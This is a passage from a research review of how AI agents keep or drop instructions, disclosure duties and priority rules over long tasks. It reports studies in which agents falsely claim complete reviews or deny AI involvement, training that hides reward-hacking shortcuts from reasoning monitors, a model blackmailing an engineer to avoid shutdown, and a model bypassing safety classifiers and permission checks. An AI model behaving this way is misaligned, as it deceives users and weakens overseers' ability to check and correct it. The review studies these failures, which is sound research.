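Most of these figures rest on 25 to 30 runs, and those for handing over a step on only 9 or 10.

The unaided rows are weak evidence about whether agents drop rules, because the agents had rarely read the rules. They opened the relevant policy file in 12 of 347 unaided runs, excluding runs where the software had already loaded the rule. GPT-5.5 ran the checks by default 92% of the time.

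The rows with the rule quoted are a fairer test. Across the four agents, quoting the rule raised disclosure from 29% to 58% of runs, while verification barely changed, from 48% to 47%. Agents that had the rule in front of them therefore met the disclosure duty at least as often as the procedural one. A vaguer reminder that contributions must comply with the project's AI policy increased disclosure only for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, and it barely changed verification. The paper's introduction reports a much larger recovery from reminders and quotations, but in its results only feedback came close to restoring both duties in most models.

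Some disclosure failures were false statements rather than omissions. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, which was scored as a violation because it named the wrong vendor. A maintainer who read that signature would still learn that an AI wrote the code, so the figures for these two models understate how often they disclosed AI involvement, the fact that matters most. Some agents made a worse error by ticking a box in the project's template to confirm that no AI had taken part.

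No agent refused banned work on its own. When the ban was quoted to them, GPT-5.5 refused in 3 of 30 runs and the other agents never refused. Even after a message that named the ban and asked them to withdraw, agents did so in only 13 of 117 cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions to add to their work but resist instructions to undo it. If so, how much an instruction interferes with the task matters more than what kind of instruction it is, since disclosing only adds a line to a description while refusing means giving up the whole contribution. Another possible explanation is that a ban conflicts with the user's request for a fix, much as the rules in Lee's documents conflicted with the user's goal.

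None of these studies varied load, and Yang and colleagues deliberately chose simple issues. Dang and colleagues had agents work under a long list of project rules, and compliance with the rules on AI-assisted contributions was 31%, compared with 58% when RepoComplianceBench quoted a single disclosure rule. This gap would be expected if a disclosure duty gets lost among many others, but the two studies also used different models, rules and scoring. Dang's figure comes only from runs that fixed the bug, so it shows, as OverclaimBench could not, that agents often broke the rules on AI assistance while the work itself succeeded.

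### Admitting to being an AI

The steepest drops in any kind of disclosure come from experiments where the prompt gives the model a human identity. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open-weight models four questions about the source and limits of their expertise. When the models had no assigned role or were assigned the role of an AI assistant, they acknowledged being an AI in over 99% of answers. When the prompt made them a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a musician or a small business owner, they did so in 36%. Some models assigned the role of a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience described a surgical residency.

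Diep did not ask outright whether the speaker was an AI, but Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) did in *Disclosure by Design*, using 20 wordings such as "Are you a human?" In most of the six text models they tested, disclosure fell from almost 100% with an ordinary assistant prompt to under 50% when the prompt assigned a simple human character. When the model was also instructed never to say that it was an AI, disclosure fell below 1.5% in every model.

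These declines occurred when a second instruction conflicted with the truthful answer. They are not attrition, because the prompts were short and answering the question took no work. The experiments therefore measure how models resolve a conflict rather than how they cope with load.

Diep's attempts to restore disclosure support this reading. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's prompt raised disclosure from 23% to 67%. If the number of instructions were the problem, an extra one should not have helped. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised disclosure only to 26%, perhaps because, as Diep suggests, a broad principle does not specify how to apply it within a role. A model may not follow even an explicit duty when another instruction directly contradicts it. Gausen and colleagues began their prompts with "Always disclose you are AI when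 asked", and disclosure stayed below 25% when the prompt also told the model to hide that it was an AI.

Disclosure did not decline over Diep's short conversations either. In the neurosurgeon role, models acknowledged being an AI in 4% of answers to the opening question and in about 31% of answers to the next three (calculated from the overall average). But the questions differed, and one was about limitations, which invites the admission. Four turns are also too few to show what happens in long tasks. A proper test of load would keep the persona fixed and ask the same question after longer conversations.

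### When an admission costs reward

Graders that check only results neither reward nor penalise most procedures, but a grader that reads the report may well score one that claims a complete review above one that admits a gap. Smyth and colleagues point out that such a grader would penalise disclosure, but they did not test this.

They also offer an explanation that depends on load. If the training tasks were easy enough for the model to finish every time, its claims to have finished were always accurate, and training never distinguished finishing the work from claiming to have finished it. The model would start making false claims only on tasks harder than those it had trained on.

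A training run at Google suggests that pressure on a model's written reasoning can remove an admission without removing the behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which used an existing run to estimate the effect of training on the reasoning. Over the run, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

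If those signs track the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% fall in cheating-related terms therefore overstates how many shortcuts went unmentioned.

This was one small run that did not feed into any released model. It varied training rather than load, and it examined the model's reasoning, not its reports to users. The result supports the claim that training pressure on admissions suppresses them, but we can still only guess whether graders of final reports exert such pressure in practice.

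### Disclosures that make the work look worse

Models do not neglect every duty to write something down. The older models in Shin's experiments recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time. A recorded reason makes the work look careful, while a list of unread files makes it look unfinished, so models may drop mainly the disclosures that count against them. The rates line up with that idea:

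| Disclosure | How often models made it | When it is due | Likely effect on how the work looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason for each decision | 97% | Every time | Better |
| AI authorship, with the rule quoted | 58% | Every time | Worse to some maintainers |
| Files left unread | 20% | Only when there is a gap | Worse |

But these results come from different models and tasks, and the least flattering disclosure is also the only one that depends on a condition. An agent has to notice the gap before it can report it. In Zhang's reminder experiments, models often failed to act when the latest message contained no sign that a duty had come due, even when the duty would not make anyone look bad.

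Agents might fail to report the files they skipped because they don't notice that the duty applies, or because reporting them would make the agents look bad. To test this, an accountant could give an agent folders of several sizes and ask it to name every file it did not read and every file with a claim in a foreign currency. The second request also requires the agent to notice when it applies, but complying doesn't make the agent look bad. If noticing is the difficulty, agents should miss both kinds of file more often as the folder grows. If they are avoiding looking bad, they should keep naming the foreign claims in the files they have read but become less likely to name the files they skipped.

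The false claims in OverclaimBench suggest that the agents had not simply forgotten the instruction to describe the scope of their review. In 409 of the 774 incomplete runs, the agent described the scope but said the review was complete. It may have lost track of what it had read, or it may have claimed completeness because such reports usually include that claim.

Models sometimes disclose things that reflect badly on them. In *Unfinished-Bench*, the six models that broke the fewest rules disclosed the violation in 73% of the sampled reports, even though admitting to a broken rule is more damaging than admitting to an unread file.

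## Whether instructions about other instructions are the weakest

The accountant's last instruction, to ignore any note in the folder that contradicts the other instructions, requires nothing until such a note turns up. The agent then has to notice the contradiction, find the instruction that the note contradicts, choose between the two and act on the choice. A plain instruction, such as writing dates year first, only has to be carried out. Instructions about other instructions may be fragile because they involve more steps at which a model can go wrong.

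Suppose, as an invented example, that each step succeeds 95% of the time at low load and 90% at high load. Compliance with the plain, one-step instruction falls from 95% to 90%, while compliance with the four-step instruction falls from 81% to 66%. The second drop is about three times as large in percentage points, but the odds of compliance shrink by similar factors, 2.1 for the plain instruction and 2.3 for the four-step one. Extra steps alone would therefore make meta-level instructions weaker at every load without making their odds fall much faster. A much steeper fall in odds would mean that load especially harms one of the steps, such as noticing.

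### A priority rule and a conditional rule

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, wrote coding prompts that tag each style rule with a number. A general rule at the top explains that if two tagged rules conflict, the one with the lower number wins. Suppose a prompt asks for two-space indentation at level 7, four-space indentation at level 3 and tabs at level 9 (the levels are invented). To comply, the model has to do the following:

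1. Notice that the general rule applies to the tagged rules.
2. Find the three rules about indentation among the others.
3. Compare the numbers and choose four spaces.
4. Indent the whole program by four spaces and ignore the other two rules.

The number of comparisons in the second step grows quickly as rules are added. Six rules form 15 pairs that might conflict, and twelve form 66, although a model that groups rules by subject can skip most of them.

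A conditional rule can depend on the answer the model is about to write, so the model can't tell from the prompt alone whether the rule applies. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) includes one such rule, which requires the keyword "paper" if the output exceeds 100 words. If a 150-word answer lacks the keyword, a reader can't tell from the answer whether the model misjudged the length or judged it correctly and still left the word out.

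Some evidence suggests that models check a condition and act on it in separate steps. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave three small open models the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They then copied the internal state at one layer from a run with a small number into a run with a large one. At certain middle layers, this almost always changed the answer. The answer almost never changed when they copied from a run that also had a large number but had "dog" and "cat" swapped in the rule. Those middle layers therefore encode whether the condition holds, and the answer word appears only in later layers. The models followed the rule at least 93% of the time and the experiment didn't vary the load, so it doesn't show which step fails first under load.

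### Conditional, tool and meta constraints in AgentIF

AgentIF, the benchmark that Qi and colleagues built, contains 707 instructions based on 50 real applications. They average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each. The best of 15 models fully followed only 27% of the instructions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are history, but the gaps between kinds of constraint are still informative. The table shows the four models whose errors Qi and colleagues analysed:

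| Model | Plain constraints | Conditional constraints | Conditional, if 30% of failures became successes | Tool constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 60% | 38% | 56% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 35% | 55% | 43% |
| QwQ-32B | 58% | 36% | 55% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 41% | 59% | 44% |

All 15 models followed conditional constraints less often than plain ones, by 13 to 24 percentage points. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that a model had failed to follow, deleted the condition so that the constraint always applied, and ran the prompt again. If the model now complied, they counted the original failure as a missed condition. More than 30% of the failures were missed conditions. In the rest, the model failed even without the condition.

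The fourth column is a rough calculation from that result. Fixing 30% of the failures would bring conditional constraints to about the same level as plain ones, so missed conditions could account for nearly the whole gap. But the 30% may be too high, since some failed constraints would probably pass on a second run after any small change in wording. Qi and colleagues also scored a conditional constraint only when its condition held, so a model wasn't penalized for applying a rule when it shouldn't have.

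Models also did poorly on tool constraints, which are rules about which tools the model may or must use and how. The most common errors were using a forbidden tool and leaving out a required one. Reasoning models left out required tools more often, perhaps because they relied on information learned in training.

About a quarter of the instructions contained what Qi and colleagues call meta constraints. Some tell the model to follow only one of several constraints, some add detail to a constraint, and some rank constraints by priority. Models generally did worst on the first type, so priority rules were not the weakest even within this group.

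Scores fell as instructions grew longer, and models almost never followed every constraint in instructions of more than 6,000 words. Qi and colleagues did not break this result down by type of constraint, so it doesn't show whether scores on conditional constraints fell faster. Part of the drop occurs because longer instructions have more constraints to satisfy at once.

Current models still break instructions of this kind. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, added instructions about behaviour to tasks that a reference model could otherwise solve. In 30.6% of the failed attempts, the agent passed every check on the outcome and the final response but broke an instruction. Agents most often broke instructions about what to say and how to format it, when to ask for clarification or proceed without it, and which procedures to follow. The instructions about clarification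 are largely conditional, but those about content and format are ordinary parts of a task, so conditional rules don't stand out as the weakest. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the instructions about clarification, which suggests the weakness isn't permanent.

### System instructions against user messages

The most heavily tested priority rule is that system instructions outrank the user's. In short tests, the best models now follow it almost perfectly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.99% of attacks in which a user tried to override system or developer instructions.

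Results vary more across a wider range of models. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) of the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between a system rule and a single user message. Mean compliance with the system rule was 84.6%, compared with 96.6% in control cases without a conflict. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3% and Qwen3-235B 60.4%.

Compliance with the system rule varied widely depending on what the rule demanded. Models kept to permitted topics and opinions in 94% of cases, followed format rules in 85%, and obeyed restrictions on which tools to call in 71%. They obeyed a ban on all tools least often, in 53% of cases. A priority rule therefore does not protect every instruction equally.

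When a user asked outright for a violation, compliance with a plain system rule was 78%. It rose to 93% when the rule also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Adding a scripted refusal for such requests lowered the score to 85%, and DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 89% to 41%. But models then had to give the scripted refusal as well as keep the original rule, so the drop may only mean that they often failed to give the refusal, not that they broke the original rule more often.

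These tests used a single user turn, so they say nothing about long conversations. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, varied the distance by placing zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system rule and a user message that contradicted it. When a model broke the system rule, a judge model read its reasoning and assigned the failure to the first step that went wrong:

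- **Identification:** the reasoning left out or misstated a relevant instruction.
- **Resolution:** the reasoning covered both instructions but gave priority to the wrong one.
- **Realisation:** the reasoning reached the right decision, but the answer did not follow it.

More exchanges generally meant more violations, especially of format rules. With no exchanges in between, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at resolution, but identification failures increasingly replaced these as the conversation lengthened. Gemma-4-31B showed a similar shift on format rules, although it failed less often. Distance seems to have hurt these two models' ability to find the rule more than their ability to choose between rules.

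Safety rules gave a different result. Gemma's compliance stayed high at every conversation length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke these rules slightly more often as conversations grew, mostly through realisation failures. In one, the system prompt forbade the model to reveal an access code, and the user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt. The model noted in its reasoning that the answer must not contain the code, but then included it in the pseudocode. This looks more like a slip than the cases in which agents read a rule and decided to override it.

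The steepest decline came in a test on Gemma. The system prompt required the model to respond only in English, and in the last message the user asked it to rewrite its previous response in French. Compliance with the system prompt fell from 61.7% after one inserted exchange to 0% after eight. When Kariyappa and Suh asked the model whether the request conflicted with a higher-priority instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length, so the system rule was clearly still available to it. But their question prompted the model to look for a conflict, and it may not have noticed one before it wrote in French. Similarly, in the reminder experiments, GPT-4o could recall an earlier fact but failed to act on it unprompted.

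A reminder to follow the higher-priority instruction, placed after the conflicting message, sharply reduced violations of format rules. This seems to contradict IHEval, the 2025 benchmark that Kariyappa and Suh adapted. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that IHEval found that stating the order of priority in the prompt helps little. The reminder's position could explain the difference, since a reminder next to the conflict also makes the conflict easier to notice.

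These results don't establish that priority rules decline faster than other instructions. A system rule that nobody contradicts may also weaken over eight exchanges. Gemma passed 96% of format checks after eight exchanges when the last message was compatible with the system rule, which suggests that distance alone does little harm. However, Kariyappa and Suh report that control for only one conversation length, so it doesn't show how compliance changes as conversations get longer.

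### More conflicts at the same time

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of conflicts instead. Their three sets of coding tasks had 6, 8 and 12 priority levels, with no conflicts in the first set, 4 in the second and up to 11 in the third. Once the conflicts were resolved, the program had to satisfy the same number of rules in every set, so a fall in the score should mainly reflect the difficulty of sorting out priorities.

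Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 steps from one set to the next harder one (two steps for each of six models). Between the easiest and the hardest set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 24.1 percentage points and Qwen3.5-9B lost 6.8. The smaller loss doesn't show that Qwen3.5-9B is robust, because it passed only about 8% of the coding tasks in the main benchmark, which left little room for its accuracy to fall.

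The scoring also magnifies the decline, because a program succeeded only if it followed every winning rule and passed all functional tests. A fall from 92% to 84% on each of six winning rules would lower the share of fully compliant programs from about 61% to 35%. The total number of instructions also rose with the number of conflicts, so some of the decline may come from having more text to read.

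The best model on the whole benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the coding tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% with high reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each lost about 8 points when larger rather than smaller numbers marked higher priority, although the order of priority was the same. Models that resist a user's attempt to override a system rule can evidently still struggle to apply an unfamiliar ranking to many rules.

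### Instructions about the model's own reasoning

Instructions about how a model should reason are procedural, but they allow an unusually clean comparison because the same instruction can apply to the reasoning or to the answer. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 questions, each with one rule, such as to use no commas or to write in French. On average, models followed the rule 57.3% of the time when it applied to the answer and 15.6% when it applied to the reasoning. No model reasoned entirely in capitals or in JSON when told to.

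Compliance in the reasoning was also lower on harder problems. Across the five sets of questions, it correlated with accuracy in every model, with an average correlation of 0.78. But compliance in the answer fell too, and for Qwen3-235B it fell about 44 percentage points more than compliance in the reasoning. The gap between the two narrowed from 69.8 points on school arithmetic to 26.2 on competition mathematics.

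That comparison favours the reasoning, where compliance had little room to fall. A gap of 69.8 points means the model followed the rule in its reasoning at most 30.2% of the time, even on the easy problems. The result is therefore good evidence that the model follows the rule less often in its reasoning, but no evidence that compliance there falls faster as problems get harder.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that training is responsible, since reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and puts little weight on the reasoning. Further training on rewritten examples raised compliance in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning from 11% to 27%, so models can learn to follow such rules better. Newer models may already follow them better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning better than its predecessor, but considers this a concern because such a model may be harder to monitor.

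### An experiment that varies load

Only two of these experiments deliberately varied load on priority rules, and neither compared them with a plain rule under the same load. For conditional rules, AgentIF's scores by length do not separate them from the rest. The missing experiment would ask for the same result in three ways. The accountant could want every amount in euros, and the instruction could be:

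- **Plain:** "Report all amounts in euros."
- **Conditional:** "If the folder contains a claim from abroad, report all amounts in euros."
- **Priority:** the system prompt asks for euros and states that it outranks the user, and a later message asks for dollars.

One program could score all three versions, because the correct output is the same. Each version would run with folders of 5, 20 and 50 files, and separately with 0, 10 and 40 exchanges between the instruction and the task. Some folders should contain no claim from abroad, to catch agents that use euros regardless, and some conversations should contain no request for dollars. The wording should be adjusted in pilot runs until all three versions start at about the same compliance rate.

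To separate noticing from acting, half of the runs would include a line just before the report that states the relevant fact without repeating what to do about it, such as "This folder contains a claim from abroad" or "The system prompt and the last message ask for different currencies." The line should restore most of the compliance lost under load if agents fail because they don't notice, but make little difference if they notice and then choose wrongly or don't carry out the choice. Meta-level instructions would count as eroding faster only if compliance with the conditional or priority version fell further than compliance with the plain one in both percentage points and odds.

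## Whether training a specification into a model protects it

Compaction can delete a rule from an agent's context, and a long session can bury it under later text. Neither can happen to a rule the model learned in training, because that rule is part of the model's weights. One hope behind training models on a specification or constitution is that a model that has learned to report unfinished work will do so whether the folder holds five files or five hundred, even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

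Training a specification into a model may not protect it, because the same training also favours finishing the task. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, a late checkpoint of o3 usually broke a promise about its tools when it believed the grader rewarded completion. Compaction can't delete a trained duty, but the model can still fail to notice that it applies, or override it.

In principle, training should also protect disclosure duties better than procedures that users set. Developers can't train in the accountant's instruction to open each file individually, because they don't know about it. They can only train a general duty to follow users' procedures, and once compaction has removed the procedure, the agent has nothing to follow. An agent trained to say what it did not do needs no further text to follow that duty.

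### How developers train on a specification

In early constitutional training, a model compared answers against written principles, and developers turned its verdicts into a reward. The model in training never saw the principles and had to infer them from which answers scored well. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the text itself to reasoning models:

1. Developers train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
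2. They put the relevant part of the specification in the system prompt, have the model answer requests while citing it in its reasoning, and then delete the system prompt from the record.
3. They fine-tune the model on these records, so that it learns to recall rules that are no longer in front of it.
4. They apply reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can read the specification.

The middle two steps resemble practice for compaction, since the model learns to apply rules that are missing from its context. But OpenAI used the method for rules about which requests to refuse. Its published results cover needless refusals and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals.

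*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer method, which starts before the model has learned to chat. The base model first trains on generated documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. It then trains on example conversations, including some in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude drafts each answer and rewrites it using the relevant part of the constitution. The model then goes through reinforcement learning in varied environments.

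Anthropic adopted these methods after its earlier training did not carry over to agentic tasks. Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and in invented scenarios the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding tool definitions to the chat environments improved behaviour faster, even though the tasks never required the tools.

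Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted such temptations lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included reasoning about why it resisted, the rate fell to about 3%, and a much smaller set of advice conversations worked equally well. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining in situations that safety training didn't cover. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) similarly attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained by deliberative alignment to the base model. A duty taught only in chat may therefore have little influence on an agent fifty tool calls into a job. However, these experiments tested for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, so they don't show whether the training also makes models better at following procedures or making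 disclosures.

### Safety norms after compaction

Chen measured a smaller loss of safety norms after compaction, which seems to support the hope that training a specification into a model protects it. Agents seldom broke these norms even when the summary left them out, presumably because of their training.

However, Chen's models took the forbidden action in 47% of sessions when they were given no rule. That average covers five organisation-specific rules and four safety norms, and would fit rates of about 77% for the organisation-specific rules and 9% for the safety norms. If summaries then dropped 65% of the rules in each group, the violation rates would be 50% and 6%, which is what Chen observed after compaction. The whole gap between the groups could therefore come from how models behave without a rule.

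This suggests that a trained norm can survive the loss of its text. It doesn't show that the norm would survive load, because the sessions were short. It also doesn't extend easily to other duties, since the norms all concern harm. Compaction caused no violations of the norms against disclosing a customer's social security number or disabling audit logs. Violations rose by 14 points (three of 21 sessions) for deleting production data and by 10 points (two sessions) for reading a private access key, but by 67 points for the rule that emails must be in English. Developers have good reason to train models never to leak personal data, but no reason to train them to write only in English.

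For other duties, agents' default behavior is the equivalent of Chen's no-rule condition. Yang and colleagues found that coding agents disclosed their use of AI in 29% of runs when they had to find a project's rules themselves. GPT-5.5, however, performed the required checks in 92% of runs whether or not anyone had quoted the rule. A procedure can evidently become a habit that doesn't depend on the prompt. Unlike disclosure, running checks also helps an agent pass the tests that graders commonly use.

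### An arbitrary rule learned in training

A better test would train a model on a rule unrelated to harm and leave the rule out of the prompt. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented trading world. The model reads about five ships and a trade route and chooses which ship to send. The right choice under a seven-clause Charter is often not the cheapest ship.

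They first trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 example decisions in which the Charter and profit pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time without any reminder. It had learned this arbitrary rule from the documents.

However, compliance fell to 13% when 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) instead showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the Charter. The model could still recall the Charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before. A model's stated agreement with its constitution is therefore weak evidence that the model will follow it.

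The collapse is less surprising given that the 164 examples, though only 2% of the total, were the only ones that showed which motive should win. The same could happen in ordinary training. On most short tasks, reading every file takes an agent little extra effort, and the grading favors neither method. On a few long tasks, the procedure may lower the score, and those tasks could teach the model to drop it. Nobody has tested this with a procedure, but the experiment shows that a small number of conflicting examples can be enough to decide which motive wins.

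Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the Charter's choice cost than the cheapest ship. As the price difference grew, compliance fell sharply with conflicting examples but stayed about the same without them. A price difference is not load in the sense used here, but a long task also makes many procedures more burdensome to follow.

When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the seven clauses, training on the documents raised compliance with the other two by 34 points in GLM-4.5-Air, to 53%, but by only 11 points in Gemma 3 27B, to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them. This matters for any duty that appears only as a sentence in the document, because a specification contains far more duties than developers can demonstrate.

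Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. When Gemma 4 26B answered without reasoning, the Charter documents raised compliance by 34 points if ordinary fine-tuning followed, but by only 8 if reinforcement learning followed. When the model did reason, it often used ideas from the Charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it, but then chose the cheapest ship.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because the experiments rewarded different behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues used environments aimed at harmlessness, which reward behaviour in line with the constitution, while Baines and colleagues used tasks that rewarded profit-seeking and Charter-following equally. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit a reward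 that encourages cheating. They also report better behaviour in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their open models and simplified training may not match what leading developers do.

### How well models follow published specifications

Two studies from 2025 tested whether released models follow the documents their developers had published. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 20 prompts for each of 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When each developer's own models judged the answers, Anthropic's models complied 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

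These figures don't measure how often users would encounter a violation, because the researchers chose prompts to produce a mixture of good and bad answers. They also searched for prompts using GPT-4.1 as the model under test, which may have made the set harder for OpenAI's models. Google's statements came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, so the 64% may be weak evidence about the effect of training Gemini on a specification.

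On individual statements, GPT models did well on OpenAI's rule that refusals should be short and free of preaching, while most other models did poorly. This rule is about form, and OpenAI's models are the most likely to have learned it. Nearly every model scored badly on the statement about preventing imminent harm, which calls for a disclaimer about the assistant's lack of expertise and only generic advice. The judges failed models that explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues blame the statement's wording, because those answers served its purpose. A low score on a disclosure duty can therefore mean either that the model prioritized helping or that the duty was badly written.

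In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following the user's wishes and giving sound business advice. They checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. In a random sample, all five models violated it on 1.1% of requests. On requests where the models disagreed strongly, all five violated it 5.1% of the time, often because the specification's principles conflicted.

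The three judge models in that study agreed only moderately. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. In one disputed case, a model said it had no access to any real bank's method, then explained how a bank might assess loans. Claude accepted the answer, but o3 failed it for not stating that the assistant was not a licensed financial professional. If judges can't agree on when a disclaimer is due, training that relies on them will reward disclaimers inconsistently.

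More recently, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 adheres to its constitution better than Sonnet 4.6 did. Neither of the 2025 studies used long or tool-heavy tasks, and *SpecEval* left even multi-turn conversations to later work. The two studies therefore measure differences in how well models follow a specification under about the lightest load possible, not how adherence changes as the load increases.

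### Refusals in long contexts

Refusing harmful requests is the trained behaviour that researchers have studied most in long contexts. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four agents harmful and harmless tasks that required several tool calls, and padded the prompt with up to 200,000 tokens of unrelated text. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after the task:

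| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks as padding grew | Performance on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the context limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest tested |

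(The range for Grok reflects a disagreement between the paper's abstract and its results.)

Grok refused less often, but its performance on harmful tasks collapsed along with the rest, so fewer refusals did not mean more harm. That makes it hard to interpret the drop as the loss of a trained duty. GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are equally hard to interpret as better safety, because it was failing harmless tasks too. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Filters run by the companies hosting the models may also have contributed.

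GPT-5 shows that a trained refusal can hold when a prompt is padded to 200,000 tokens. But the padding added no work to the task, and an agent can refuse as soon as it reads the request. It has to report unread files at the end, after it has done the work and has a result to present.

### Honesty and constraints in long agentic work

The best evidence on whether training protects a duty to disclose comes from Smyth and colleagues' study of file reviews. When Claude Fable 5 had left files unread, it usually claimed a complete review, even though Anthropic trains Claude to be honest and the prompts asked it to say what the review covered.

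Newer models may do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It reports that an automated audit found the model less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have completed a task. But the model was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, as it more often complied with system prompts asking it to state minor falsehoods.

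Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use also found the model working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started subagents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, although one long session can contain many completions. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. This fits the doubt that training protects a specification, since the model sometimes put finishing the task ahead of rules that Anthropic cared about.

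OpenAI reports similar progress. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol and was better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI cautions that the model sometimes recognises evaluations, which limits what they show about its behaviour elsewhere. The company now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. Both companies' results compare a model with earlier models, not short tasks with long ones. They suggest that compliance has improved overall, but it could still fall at the same rate as tasks get longer.

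Training models directly to follow procedures has partly worked. When Shin fine-tuned models to follow a reading procedure, they learned to select the right tool but did not reliably complete the procedure. Kwon and colleagues trained a model to follow rules about its own reasoning, and it improved but still broke them most of the time.

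## How to write duties that survive long tasks

However well a model is trained, the people who write its specifications and prompts still control how a duty is worded and what the surrounding software does with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published long documents that contain such duties, but the companies drafted them differently.

### What the published documents ask for

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five values is honesty and transparency, which means the model is truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. The ranking of instructions is now part of another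 value, faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec replaced a series of more rule-like texts. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice. The older clauses are therefore a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to the current wording. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) contains duties of all three kinds.

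The main procedural duty is to stay within an agreed scope. Before a long job, the assistant and the user agree on which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The assistant should back up data before irreversible steps and prefer actions it can undo. In one example, a user asks it to unsubscribe from newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Archiving would have limited the damage to Summer Yue's inbox even after the agent had lost the instruction to wait.

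Among its disclosure duties, the assistant must tell the user when it can't complete a task within the scope and when it can't fulfil an instruction. The second duty doesn't mention instructions that the assistant could have followed but didn't, which was the usual case in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues. An agent that skipped 85 readable files would have to infer its duty to report them from more general rules about honesty.

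The meta-level duty is a procedure for deciding which instructions apply:

1. Collect the instructions in the Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages.
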